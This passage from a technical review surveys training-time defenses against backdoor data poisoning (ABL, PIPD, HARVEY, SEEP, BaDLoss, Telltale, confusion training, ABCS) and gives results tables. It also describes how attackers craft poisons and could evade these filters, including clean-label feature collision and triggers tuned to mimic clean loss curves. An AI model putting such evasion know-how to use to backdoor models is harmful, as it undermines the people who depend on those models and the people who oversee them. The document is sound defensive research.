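ASD depends on the verified images, but it tolerated a few mistakes among them. With up to three poisons in the starting set, every attack tested succeeded less than 5% of the time. With four, Blend succeeded 99.9% of the time and an attack with correctly labelled poisons succeeded 98.9% of the time. Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who designs the trigger to produce small gradients, which should make the poisons' losses fall slowly. This attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defense and 1.4% with ASD. The attacker had optimised the trigger on a separate clean model, and the researchers suspect the effect didn't carry over to the defender's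 model.

### Progressive isolation

*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) uses loss only to choose two initial sets of examples. Its method, PIPD, trains with ABL's modified loss, then presumes that the 1% of examples with the lowest loss are poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss are clean. It uses these two sets to identify which of the network's internal channels respond to the trigger.

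For each channel, PIPD computes

d = (highest activation among presumed poisons) − (μ + 3σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's activation on presumed clean images. A large d means that at least one presumed poison activates the channel far more than clean images normally do. PIPD picks the channels with the largest d in each layer, adds up their activations for every training image, and divides the totals into a high group and a low group. The low group joins the presumed clean set, which gives better estimates of μ and σ, and the process repeats.

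Repetition was essential in a test with 20% poison.

| Rounds | BadNets success | Blend success | Trojan success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 98.7% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 50.5% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

With eight rounds, PIPD caught 99.95% of the poisoned images on average over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. Isolating images by ABL's loss alone caught 90.6% and flagged 1.07%. Most of these attacks poisoned 5% of the data, so ABL could have caught at most a fifth of the poisoned images if it had isolated its usual 1% of the data. The researchers must therefore have let it isolate about as many images as were poisoned, a number a real defender wouldn't know.

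PIPD can start from a set of presumed poisons that are mostly clean images, because it uses the highest activation rather than the average. When the researchers replaced 80% of the presumed poisons with clean images, PIPD still caught at least 99.7% of the poisons in five attacks. But it needs at least a few real poisons to start from. The researchers did not test a set with none, which is what ABL's rule produced in the 5% case in *BackdoorBench*.

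Chen and colleagues assume the defender knows that the data contain poison. This assumption matters because the last step, like activation clustering, always produces two groups, so clean data would also have a high group. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PIPD can't stop an attacker who controls the whole training process and can adjust the poisons during training.

### Training a model to be as backdoored as possible

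ASD and ordinary outlier filters become more accurate as their model gets better at recognising clean data. HARVEY, which Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) propose in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, instead trains a reference model to learn the backdoor and little else, then treats the examples this model fits well as poisons. They argue that learning the backdoor is easier than learning the clean data, because a small network can learn a trigger even if it can't learn the clean classes well.

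HARVEY scores each example by the reverse cross-entropy

C × (1 − p_y)

where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the example's label and C is a constant. The score runs from 0 to C, and HARVEY cuts it at C/2. In other words, an example is suspicious if the reference model gives its label a probability above one half. The algorithm has four stages:

1. Train an ordinary model on all the data for 20 epochs. Put the half of the data with the lowest scores in a suspicious set and the other half in a presumed clean set.
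2. Start a new reference model and repeat the following for 20 rounds. Train it on the suspicious set for ten epochs, then spend one epoch unlearning the presumed clean examples that it still classifies as labelled. Score the whole dataset, split it at C/2, and use the lowest-scoring half of the suspicious part for the next round.
3. Check the examples flagged in the last round with the reference model from the first round. Return those to which the earlier model gives a high score.
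4. Delete the rest and train the final model from scratch.

If 10% of the data is poisoned and the lowest-scoring half contains all the poisons, the poisoning rate in that half is 20%. The next model therefore learns the trigger faster, and the unlearning step removes much of what it has learned about clean images. In each round, HARVEY also adds a few examples of any class that has almost disappeared from the training subset.

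By the last round, the reference model is so biased towards the target class that it also fits most clean images of that class. Stage 3 therefore uses the earlier model as a check. Without this check, HARVEY would delete those images and the final model would barely learn the class.

The table shows the main results over six attacks. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs.

| Dataset and network | Highest attack success, ABL | Highest attack success, HARVEY | Average true positive rate, HARVEY | Average precision, HARVEY | Average accuracy, no defense → HARVEY |
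|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 10.3% | 1.8% | 99.7% | 67% | 89.8% → 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 55.8% | 1.2% | 99.7% | 66% | 93.8% → 93.5% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 100.0% | 88% | 97.3% → 96.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 0.5% | 99.7% | 91% | 57.0% → 57.1% |

HARVEY caught nearly every poisoned image but also deleted a fair number of clean ones. In the BadNets test with ResNet-18, its precision was 56%, which means it deleted about 4,000 of the 45,000 clean images, or 9%. Accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because many of those images were easy ones that contributed little to training. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran HARVEY on unpoisoned data, accuracy fell by between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY took 57 minutes in total, compared with 31 for ordinary training.

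The paper credits part of this success to the reverse cross-entropy, but the evidence for that is weak. Ordinary loss, −log p_y, depends on the same probability, so both scores put the examples in the same order and only the cut-off can make a difference. When the researchers switched to ordinary loss, they used a cut-off of 5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%. HARVEY then flagged every example whose label had a higher probability than that, and accuracy fell by three to nine percentage points. A cut-off of log 2, or about 0.69, would have flagged the same examples as the original rule.

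ABL's results also vary a lot between papers. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, WaNet succeeded 56% of the time against ABL in this study but 2% of the time in Gao and colleagues' tests, which used half the poisoning rate. Both groups tuned ABL's settings separately for each attack. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the best γ depends on the attack, whereas Li and colleagues had reported that the choice of γ hardly matters.

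HARVEY is also sensitive to its settings. It uses γ = 0.01 in its own version of the modified loss, and results were stable below 0.015. At 0.02 it began to misplace poisons whose triggers vary from image to image. The weight on unlearning also defaults to 0.01, and values of 0.015 or more reduced accuracy or made the split unreliable. With 20% of the data poisoned, the attacks still failed, but accuracy against Blend and WaNet fell to just under 90%.

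Zhao and Wressnegger tested an attacker who adds many copies of one clean image, hoping that HARVEY will learn the copies instead of the trigger. The backdoor attacks still succeeded at most 2.6% of the time, though accuracy fell to 88–92%. A more direct attack would use a trigger that the network learns slowly, so that few poisons enter the first suspicious set. Every attack in the main tests succeeded more than 98% of the time without a defense, so the tests provide little evidence about backdoors that the model learns slowly or only partly.

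### When early loss is low and when it is high

Shen and Sanghavi stopped a backdoor by keeping the examples with the lowest loss, whereas ABL relies on poisons having the lowest loss. The poisoning rate is a more likely cause of this difference than the choice of attack. Shen and Sanghavi used 250 poisons and Li and colleagues used 5,000, which makes learning 20 times faster in the linear model. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier result reflects a narrow choice of attack, because it covers only simple attacks of the BadNets type. That can't be the whole explanation, since BadNets was among the attacks whose loss was almost zero after two epochs in their own experiment.

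The loss on a poisoned example with a wrong label typically goes through three phases. Before the model learns the trigger, the loss is high because the content of the image contradicts the label, so filters that remove high-loss examples work. Once the model has learned the trigger, the loss is lower than on most clean examples, and filters that remove low-loss examples work instead. By the end of training, the model has fitted nearly everything, and the difference in loss between poisoned and clean examples may be too small to use.

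Gao and colleagues found that their model, which had learned mainly from clean data, gave high losses to BadNets poisons, but one epoch of training on all the labels reduced those losses almost to zero. A filter that removes high-loss points would have caught these poisons before that epoch, and a filter that removes low-loss points would have caught them after it.

| Factor | Poisons tend to have low early loss when | Poisons tend to have high early loss when | Evidence |
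|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | many examples carry the trigger | poisons are rare | tested: loss falls faster at higher rates |
| Trigger strength | the trigger is large or vivid | the trigger is faint | tested on several image attacks |
| Augmentation | the trigger survives random cropping | cropping removes the trigger | conjecture |
| Label | the label is correct and the image is easy | the label is wrong and the model hasn't learned the trigger | tested for wrong labels; results conflict for correct ones |
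| Epoch | the model has just learned the trigger | the model hasn't learned it yet | tested |
| Pretraining | the model already finds the attacker's response easy | the model has learned the clean classes first | first case conjecture; second tested, with mixed results |

Both Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues' *BackdoorBench* tested how poisoning rate and trigger strength affect the loss. In most of the *BackdoorBench* tests, the loss fell faster on poisons than on clean images, and the difference was greater with more poisons or a stronger trigger. But in some tests of BadNets, the loss on poisons was no lower than on clean images, even though the finished backdoor worked well. Wu and colleagues suspect that random cropping during training often cut off the small BadNets patch. Li and colleagues had measured losses in training without random cropping or similar changes to the images.

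The effect of correct labels is harder to predict. In the linear model, the rest of the image supports the label, so the loss is fairly low from the start and learning the trigger reduces it less. Such poisons could look like ordinary members of their class. Some attacks also distort the image so that its real content is harder to recognise, which would raise the loss. That may be why ABL isolated no poisons in the test with half a class poisoned. But Li and colleagues reduced the success rate of an attack of the same type from 54% to 0% when only 1% of the data was poisoned. The two studies used different networks, and neither tested the effect of the label separately.

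Even after pretraining without labels, poisoned examples don't always have higher loss than clean ones. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) describes a method, DBD, that first trains most of the network without labels, so that it can't link the trigger to the target class. DBD then trains a classifier on top, treats high-loss examples as suspicious, and ignores their labels in the final training. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the suspicious half of the data contained 85% of the poisons for BadNets and 86% for WaNet, but only 42% to 56% for the other four attacks, compared with the 50% expected in a random half.

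On Tiny ImageNet, DBD's suspicious half contained between 0.4% and 4.1% of the poisons. Nearly all the poisons therefore had lower losses than most clean images, although DBD relies on poisons having higher losses. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, which are hard to learn, and DBD trains its classifier on every label for ten epochs before it measures the losses. The classifier had probably learned the trigger well before the classes.

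Pretraining may make the attacker's response easy for a language model to predict from the start, which may be one reason the loss filter missed the refusal attack described earlier.

### Choosing a filter without knowing the attack

A defender can't tell from the losses alone which phase the poisons are in, because that depends on the poisoning rate and the trigger. Tuning doesn't solve this, because a real defender doesn't have the trigger to test each setting with. The studies that gave ABL its best settings for each attack could do so because the researchers had the trigger and could measure the result.

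A defender could remove both the 5% of examples with the highest losses and the 5% with the lowest. This filter can catch poisons in either phase, but it discards about 10% of the data. None of these studies tested it. It would miss poisons whose losses are in the normal range when the defender measures them, and it could leave thousands of poisons behind if the poisoning rate is high.

Low loss is probably better used to choose which examples to inspect. ABL's modified loss can pick out a few hundred suspicious examples, and a person can check whether they share a label and an unexplained pattern. If they do, the defender can use a method such as PIPD to search the rest of the data for the same feature. Otherwise, the defender should avoid unlearning them, because unlearning clean images does more damage than leaving them out of training.

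A defender with a small trusted set can instead measure how quickly the loss on each example falls, as meta-split does. A model trained mostly on verified data initially has a high loss on wrongly labelled poisons, so a sudden fall to zero distinguishes them from difficult clean images, whose loss falls more slowly. The defender has to take two measurements close enough together to catch the fall, which may take many epochs to occur if the trigger is rare or faint.

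## Loss curves, forgetting and confidence over training

A single loss measurement depends on when the defender takes it. A defender who records the loss or prediction on every example after every epoch can compare how soon the model learned each example, how confident it became, and whether it later forgot the example.

### Forgetting, confidence and variability

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2019) defined forgetting events in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. Let cₜ be 1 if the model predicts an example's label correctly after epoch t, and 0 otherwise. A forgetting event happens at epoch t when cₜ₋₁ = 1 and cₜ = 0, so an example with the record 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 has one forgetting event. For a poisoned example, a prediction is correct if it matches the label in the training set, even if the attacker chose that label. An example that the model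 never learns has no forgetting events, and neither does one that it learns and never forgets, so the defender has to distinguish between them.

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) uses the probability pₑ that the model gives to an example's label after epoch e. Over E epochs, the confidence μ is the mean of these probabilities and the variability σ is their standard deviation:

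μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

σ = √((1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²)

Here are three invented records of five epochs each.

| Example | Probability of its label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean point | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Fast-learned backdoor poison | 0.9, 0.99, 0.99, 1, 1 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Mislabelled point | 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

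With two classes, none of these records includes a forgetting event, because the probabilities never fall. Confidence and variability still distinguish the three. The obvious filter for backdoors would delete points with high confidence and low variability.

Easy clean points have the same kind of record as the backdoor poison. A model quickly learns a sharp photograph of a ship or a review that calls a film wonderful. If 500 of 50,000 points are poisons and a fifth of the clean points are this easy, a filter that deletes everything with such a record removes 9,900 clean points along with the poisons, so its precision is about 5%. A filter for low confidence instead deletes accidental labelling errors and difficult clean points.

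### Poisons that the model forgets

Models forget some backdoor poisons during training. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) counted forgetting events among the poisons and found that those the model forgot contributed more to the attack than those it never forgot.

The gradient formula suggests a reason. A poisoned example that the model has permanently fitted produces almost no gradient, while one that it keeps forgetting produces a large gradient each time, which keeps strengthening the link between trigger and label.

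Simple filters based on forgetting can miss many poisons. Suppose the model forgets 800 of 2,500 poisons at least once. A filter that deletes only never-forgotten points would leave those 800, which are probably the most useful ones. Deleting often-forgotten points instead would catch at most those 800, along with many difficult clean points.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, tested a filter similar to the one for never-forgotten points. They ranked the examples in a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset by forgetting count and trained a new model only on highly ranked examples. The new model was about as accurate as one trained on clean data, but this selection did not reliably stop the Blend attack. Ranking by EL2N, the length of p − e_y from the gradient formula, worked better when they accumulated it over many epochs. It held Blend to a success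 rate of 2% to 6% but failed against WaNet.

### SEEP: from a few seeds to their neighbours

He, Xu and colleagues, in *SEEP* (2024), don't ask the training record to identify every poison. They use it to find a few points that are very likely to be poisons, then look for others with similar representations. SEEP works on text classifiers as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on the suspect data for three epochs and record the probability p of each example's label after every epoch.
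2. Score each example by the mean of 1/(1 − p), and take the top 1% as seeds.
3. Find the five nearest neighbours of each seed in the model's last hidden layer and add them to the suspicious set. Repeat from the enlarged set.
4. Stop when the newly added points lie where the seeds are sparse, according to a smooth density fitted to the seeds.
5. Delete the suspicious set and retrain.

The score in step 2 magnifies differences between probabilities close to 1. Suppose an easy clean review has probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 over three epochs, and a poisoned one has 0.9, 0.999 and 0.9999. Their ordinary means are 0.963 and 0.966, but their means of 1/(1 − p) are 370 and about 3,670. The last epoch contributes most of each total, so the score is closer to a measure of the highest confidence than to an average over training.

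The change greatly improved SEEP's results against LWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms in a learned pattern. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, SEEP missed 10% of the LWS poisons and deleted 6% of the clean examples. With ordinary mean confidence in step 2, it missed 37% of the poisons and deleted 46% of the clean examples, because some seeds were clean and the search spread to their clean neighbours.

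The main tests used BERT, a fairly small language model, with 20% of the data poisoned. The table gives averages over four attacks: rare words, an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure, and LWS. The last column shows how often a model trained on clean data made the mistake the attacker wanted.

| Dataset | Poisons missed | Clean examples removed | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean model |
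|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 2.4% | 3.0% | 98.4% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| OLID, offensive posts | 1.7% | 5.9% | 98.5% | 50.4% | 43.2% |
| AG News, news topics | 0.3% | 13.4% | 99.7% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| QNLI, questions and answers | 0.5% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 9.3% | 6.6% |

Most of the 50% attack success rate on OLID comes from ordinary errors, since even a clean model often classifies an altered offensive post as harmless. LWS on AG News is a clearer failure for SEEP. It missed only 0.6% of the poisons, or about 134 of 21,600, yet the attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 1% on a clean model.

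The search for neighbours accounts for much of the method's effect against LWS. When He and colleagues deleted the same number of examples by training record alone, LWS still succeeded 96% of the time on SST-2, compared with 29% under the full method. The search added little against the inserted-sentence attack, since the training record alone cut that attack's success to 4%. He and colleagues suggest that the model takes longer to link the synonym pattern to its label, so many LWS poisons don't reach extreme confidence within three epochs.

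SEEP takes 1% of the data as seeds, whatever the poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it reduced the success rate of the LWS attack from 84% to 26% on SST-2, close to the 22% for a clean model, and from 95% to 30% on QNLI, compared with 13% for a clean model. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, at least nine in ten seeds would be clean, and the neighbour search would probably start in the wrong places. If the data contain no poison, every seed is clean, but in tests on clean data SEEP lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

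### BaDLoss: distance from known clean curves

SEEP looks for unusually high confidence, but models learn some backdoors more slowly than clean data. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, plotted the average loss curves of seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Some fell faster than the clean curve and others more slowly. The poisoning rate could reverse this order, as with a faint overlay of random noise, which was much harder to learn than ordinary images when there were few poisons but easier when there were enough.

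The BaDLoss filter treats any example with an unusual loss curve as suspicious. The defender mixes 250 verified clean examples into the suspect data, trains for 30 epochs and records each example's loss after every epoch. Each example's losses form a vector, and its score is the average straight-line distance from that vector to the 50 nearest vectors of verified examples. The defender deletes the 40% of the data with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

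The three invented records show how this treats different kinds of example. The loss is −log p, which gives the following curves.

| Example | Loss after each epoch | Distance from the ordinary clean curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean point | 1.61, 0.69, 0.22, 0.11, 0.05 | 0 |
| Fast-learned backdoor poison | 0.11, 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0 | 1.67 |
| Mislabelled point | 3.00, 3.00, 2.30, 1.20, 0.51 | 3.60 |

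Both unusual curves lie some way from the clean one, but the mislabelled point's curve is more than twice as far away. Loss can't go below zero, so a fast-learned point's curve can't be far below a falling clean curve, while a slowly learned point's curve can be far above it. Some of the 250 verified examples will also be easy ones with curves like the fast-learned poison's, and the score uses the nearest examples. BaDLoss should therefore find slow poisons more readily than fast ones. It may have to delete many hard clean points before it reaches the fast poisons, which could be one reason it needs to delete so much.

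Alex and colleagues designed BaDLoss for datasets that several attackers have poisoned at once. They ran seven attacks together on CIFAR-10, poisoning about 8% of the images in total, and six on the German traffic sign dataset, poisoning about 10%.

| Dataset | Defense | Accuracy | Average attack success | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.8% | 81.1% | 100.0% |
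| CIFAR-10 | Spectral signatures | 90.8% | 46.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BaDLoss | 88.4% | 8.0% | 33.5% |
| Traffic signs | None | 97.1% | 89.2% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs | Spectral signatures | 96.6% | 80.8% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs | BaDLoss | 94.8% | 10.3% | 49.3% |

The attack that did best against BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 lays wavy stripes over correctly labelled images. BaDLoss reduced the attack's success rate only from 45% to 34%.

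BaDLoss removed 40% of CIFAR-10, or 20,000 images. Only about 4,000 images were poisoned, so it deleted at least 16,000 clean ones, more than a third of the clean data. When each attack was used alone, BaDLoss reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 to 4%, but accuracy fell from about 92% to 85%. On the traffic signs, single attacks still succeeded 33% of the time on average. The noise overlay succeeded 67% of the time alone and 10% when the other attacks were present. Alex and colleagues chose BaDLoss's settings on CIFAR-10 and kept them for the traffic signs, which is a fairer test than tuning on each dataset.

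One attack can also make another more effective. On the traffic signs, a one-pixel trigger in the corner succeeded 1% of the time when it was the only attack and 93% of the time when the other attacks were present. The researchers suspect that a patch trigger in the same corner had made the network sensitive to that area. A defender who tests a filter against each attack separately could miss this interaction.

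Attackers could also exploit the effect of the poisoning rate. If the noise overlay is slower to learn than clean images at a low rate and faster at a high one, its loss curve may look clean at some rate in between. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could match clean curves by choosing the trigger and the rate, or by optimising the poisons. They also warn that BaDLoss may delete too many examples from small classes, whose curves are less stable.

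### Telltale: how the loss fluctuates late in training

Late in training, when the average losses of clean and poisoned points have become too close to separate, the individual curves still fluctuate, and Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), use those late fluctuations. Their filter, Telltale, needs no verified clean examples:

1. Train on the suspect data and record each example's loss after every epoch. When the loss on held-out data stops improving, continue for a fixed number of epochs.
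2. Discard the part of each curve before that point. In a run of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, this typically leaves the last 25 to 35.
3. Compress each remaining curve with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a shorter vector.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, and keep the amplitude and phase of each wave.
5. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels isolated points as outliers. It doesn't have to produce two groups, so it can leave a clean dataset almost intact.

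For a sequence s₀, …, sₙ₋₁, the transform is

Fₖ = Σₜ sₜ exp(−2πikt/n)

The amplitude |Fₖ| measures how strongly the sequence fluctuates at frequency k, and the phase measures when the peaks occur. For example, the sequences (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0) differ at every step but have the same amplitudes. Comparing amplitudes can therefore identify examples that fluctuate in the same way at different times.

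The transform alone preserves the distances between sequences, apart from a constant factor, so any improvement in the clustering has to come from splitting the result into amplitude and phase. The coordinates of the compressed vector don't correspond to epochs, so its frequencies have no simple meaning. The case for this step is mainly experimental.

In a test on CIFAR-10, removing the transform cut the true positive rate from 99.9% to 83% and raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 40%. Removing the autoencoder worsened the results by a similar amount. Both changes alter the scale of the data, so part of the decline may come from an unsuitable clustering radius if the radius was left at its usual value. The evidence for discarding the early epochs is easier to interpret. When Telltale used whole curves, including those epochs, it caught 90% of the poisons and removed 2.1% of the clean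 images.

One of the harder attacks was a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on images of one class, such as planes. To teach the model this restriction, the attacker also adds cover examples, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels. The poisons in this attack often had higher losses than clean images, whereas poisons with the same patch in an ordinary backdoor had consistently lower losses. The adaptive Blend attack in the table also uses cover examples, and each of its poisons carries only part of the trigger.

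| Data and attack | Poisoning rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, source-specific patch | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive Blend | 0.3% | 95.3% | 1.97% |
| Film reviews, misspelled word | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |
| Spoken digits, noise | 1% | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| Age from a photograph, white square | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

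The model in the last row predicts a number rather than a class, so filters that compare classes don't apply. Loss curves can still be used, because every example has a loss.

Telltale missed 67 of the WaNet poisons. For 40 of these, the model did not predict the attacker's class, which suggests it had never learned them. The other 27 are probably too few to matter, since WaNet could not reach a high success rate on this dataset even at a poisoning rate of 1%, or 500 images. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Telltale removed 1.24% of the images, or about 620. When Gao and colleagues forced the same data into two clusters with k-means, the false positive rate was 51%.

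### Confusion training: what survives when clean patterns don't

All these filters rely on differences that arise on their own during training, whereas *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) creates a difference on purpose. Its method, confusion training, trains the model on clean inputs with wrong labels and then checks which labels in the suspect data the model can still predict.

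The defender needs a set of clean inputs and starts from a model trained normally on the suspect data. Every further training step uses two batches. One comes from the suspect data with its given labels. The other comes from the clean set, and each input in it gets a random label other than the true one. The loss combines them with a weight λ:

L = (1/λ) × [ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) × ℓ(clean batch with wrong labels)]

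With λ = 20, for instance, the wrongly labelled batch makes up 95% of the weight, so a picture of a ship mostly teaches the model to predict some other class. The wrong labels change at every step, so the model can't memorise them. But no clean input carries the trigger, so nothing in the clean batch contradicts the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. After enough steps, the model fails on most clean images but still predicts the attacker's label for most poisons. The defender flags every example whose label the model still predicts.

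A model that guessed at random among ten classes would match 10% of the clean labels. Excluding the true label when randomly choosing wrong labels pushes the match rate below 10%. Qi and colleagues reduce false positives further by repeating the process, each time dropping the examples with the highest loss from the suspect batch so that poisons make up more of it. They also use clustering to find the classes that seem to contain poisons, and flag examples only in those classes.

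With 2,000 clean images, confusion training caught at least 96% of the poisons in each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and removed at most 3.5% of the clean images. After retraining, every attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. Confusion training caught all of the poisons in the two attacks that used correct labels. The clean images don't need labels, since the model trained on the suspect data can label them accurately enough.

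The filter was less precise with fewer clean images. With 250, it caught 84% to 100% of the poisons, but its false positive rate ranged from 2% to 21%, and it deleted 12.5% of an unpoisoned dataset. The final models were still at least 91.7% accurate, compared with about 94% without a defense.

Qi and colleagues also tested the method on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, with 1% of them poisoned. It caught at least 99.5% of the poisons in three attacks and removed only 0.1% of the clean images. About 90% of the images it removed were poisoned, a much higher precision than most filters achieve at such a low poisoning rate. They suggest that a large dataset is harder to memorise, so the wrong labels disrupt the clean patterns more thoroughly. They filtered with a small network and then trained one more than ten times as large on the remaining images. The larger network was 81% accurate and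 the attacks failed completely, so a defender can filter with a much smaller model than the final one.

The method assumes that the model can still recognise the trigger after it has lost the clean patterns. Attackers can try to make the trigger depend on those patterns. In one such attack, the trigger shifts each image's label to the next class in a list, so the model has to recognise the true class to choose the label. Confusion training caught 87% of these poisons and reduced the attack's success rate to 5.7%. The true positive rate also fell, to 84%, when the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds nothing foreign to it. In *SCR*, the same filter caught none of the poisons when the trigger was reduced colour depth, which shows that the assumption can fail entirely.

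The results also depended on the network. ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 gave stable results, but VGG16 and DenseNet121 often failed, even after the researchers tuned the settings for each.

### Keeping the uncertain examples

A defender can also look for examples that are safe to keep. Zhao and Wressnegger's Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS) trains the final model on a coreset, a subset meant to carry most of the information in the full data. It keeps the examples that the model stays uncertain about for longest. This discards easy clean examples along with the poisoned ones, so the defender doesn't need to tell them apart.

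Uncertainty here means the entropy of the predicted probabilities over all classes c:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. It doesn't depend on the example's label. With two classes and logarithms to base 2, the average entropy over the five epochs is 0.64 for the ordinary record, 0.13 for the fast-learned poison and 0.58 for the mislabelled point. A filter that keeps high-entropy examples would drop the poison and keep the other two. So ABCS doesn't remove ordinary labelling errors, and it could keep a slowly learned poison because it resembles one.

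The full method has three stages. ABCS first trains on all the data for ten epochs and uses the average entropy of correctly classified examples to decide how many examples to keep. It then runs 40 selection epochs, and in each one it:

- trains on all the data,
- partly unlearns the examples whose entropy is above average,
- measures every example's entropy again, rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and adds them to a running total.

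Finally, it trains a new model from scratch on the examples with the highest totals.

The unlearning step widens the gap between the two groups by training the uncertain examples towards a softened label, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning pushes the loss up without limit. With ten classes, the target is 0.19 for the example's own class and 0.09 for each of the others, so the model should still favour the right class slightly. Most poisons have low entropy by this point and are left out of the step, so the model stays confident about them.

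Zhao and Wressnegger found that selecting examples by a running total of their entropy across epochs was far more stable than selecting them by their entropy in a single epoch. The single-epoch selections sometimes contained almost no poisons but more often contained many, and they got worse towards the end of training.

ABCS kept between 54% and 58% of the images in tests of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, most of them at a poisoning rate of 5%. The average attack success rate was 1.8%, and accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without a defense. Adaptive Blend was the most successful attack, at 5.7%. About 0.5% of the images kept under that attack were poisons, roughly 150 of the original 2,500. HARVEY, the earlier filter by the same researchers, left adaptive Blend with a success rate of 75%.

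With ABCS, accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 was 94.8%, compared with 94.6% for training on all the images. BaDLoss deletes a similar share of CIFAR-10 but lowers accuracy by several percentage points. This is probably because BaDLoss removes unusual clean images while ABCS removes easy ones, though the two studies also used different networks. On unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet, which has only 500 images per class, ABCS lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

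Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that they have no theory to explain why the selection excludes poisons. Forgettable poisons, which the model repeatedly learns and forgets, are an obvious threat. Their entropy may stay high for many epochs, in which case ABCS would keep the poisons that help an attack most.

### Cost, and data that the model sees only once

Storing thirty losses for each of 50,000 examples takes about six megabytes, and ABCS needs only one running total per example. The extra training is a larger overhead than storage. BaDLoss adds 30 epochs and measures the loss on the whole dataset after each one. Measuring takes about a third as much computation as training, so the filter uses the equivalent of about 40 training epochs. The final model then trains for 100 epochs on 60% of the data, which takes as much computation as 60 epochs on all of it. The total is therefore about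 the same as 100 epochs of ordinary training.

ABCS similarly saves time because its final dataset is small. Its total time was 0.97 times that of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 0.75 times on traffic signs and 1.25 times on Tiny ImageNet. Telltale removes few examples, so it saves little time in the final run, and its filtering runs took between 30 and 400 epochs. SEEP needs only three epochs, but it fine-tunes a pretrained language model.

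These methods don't carry over directly to large language models, because developers often train them on most of their text only about once. An example that the model sees once has only one training loss, so its loss can't vary over training and it can't have a forgetting event. Telltale would have no data to analyze, because it uses only the epochs after the model has converged.

A defender could save copies of the model during a single pass through the training data and measure every example's loss on each copy. With ten copies, the measurements alone would take about three times as much compute as the training run. Before the model reaches an example, the loss on that example reflects only what the model has learned from other examples, including other poisons. Afterwards, it also reflects any memory of the example itself. Two identical poisons at different places in the training order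 would therefore have different loss curves, and the defender would have to correct for position before comparing them.

Training a small model on the data for several epochs would give proper curves with less compute. Qi and colleagues' ImageNet test supports the idea of filtering with a small network, but both of their networks classified images and trained for many epochs. A small language model may not learn a backdoor that a large one picks up in a single pass, in which case its curves would look normal. These filters are more promising for fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller and the model often sees each example several times.

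## Correctly labelled poisons that look normal

Many of the scores above work best when a poison's label contradicts its content. The contradiction raises the loss, increases the gradient norm and places the poison among examples with a different label. If the label is correct, the attacker has to rely entirely on small changes to the input. Four families of attack do this, and some leave much clearer traces than others.

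### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) introduced the feature-collision attack, in which a slightly altered image of a frog has almost the same representation in the network as a target image of a plane. One poisoned image can be enough if the defender trains only the last layer of an existing network. The researchers tested this on a dog-versus-fish classifier with 1,801 training images, one of them poisoned. The attack succeeded with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

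The last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Fitting them all turned the boundary between the classes by an average of 23 degrees, which left the target on the wrong side.

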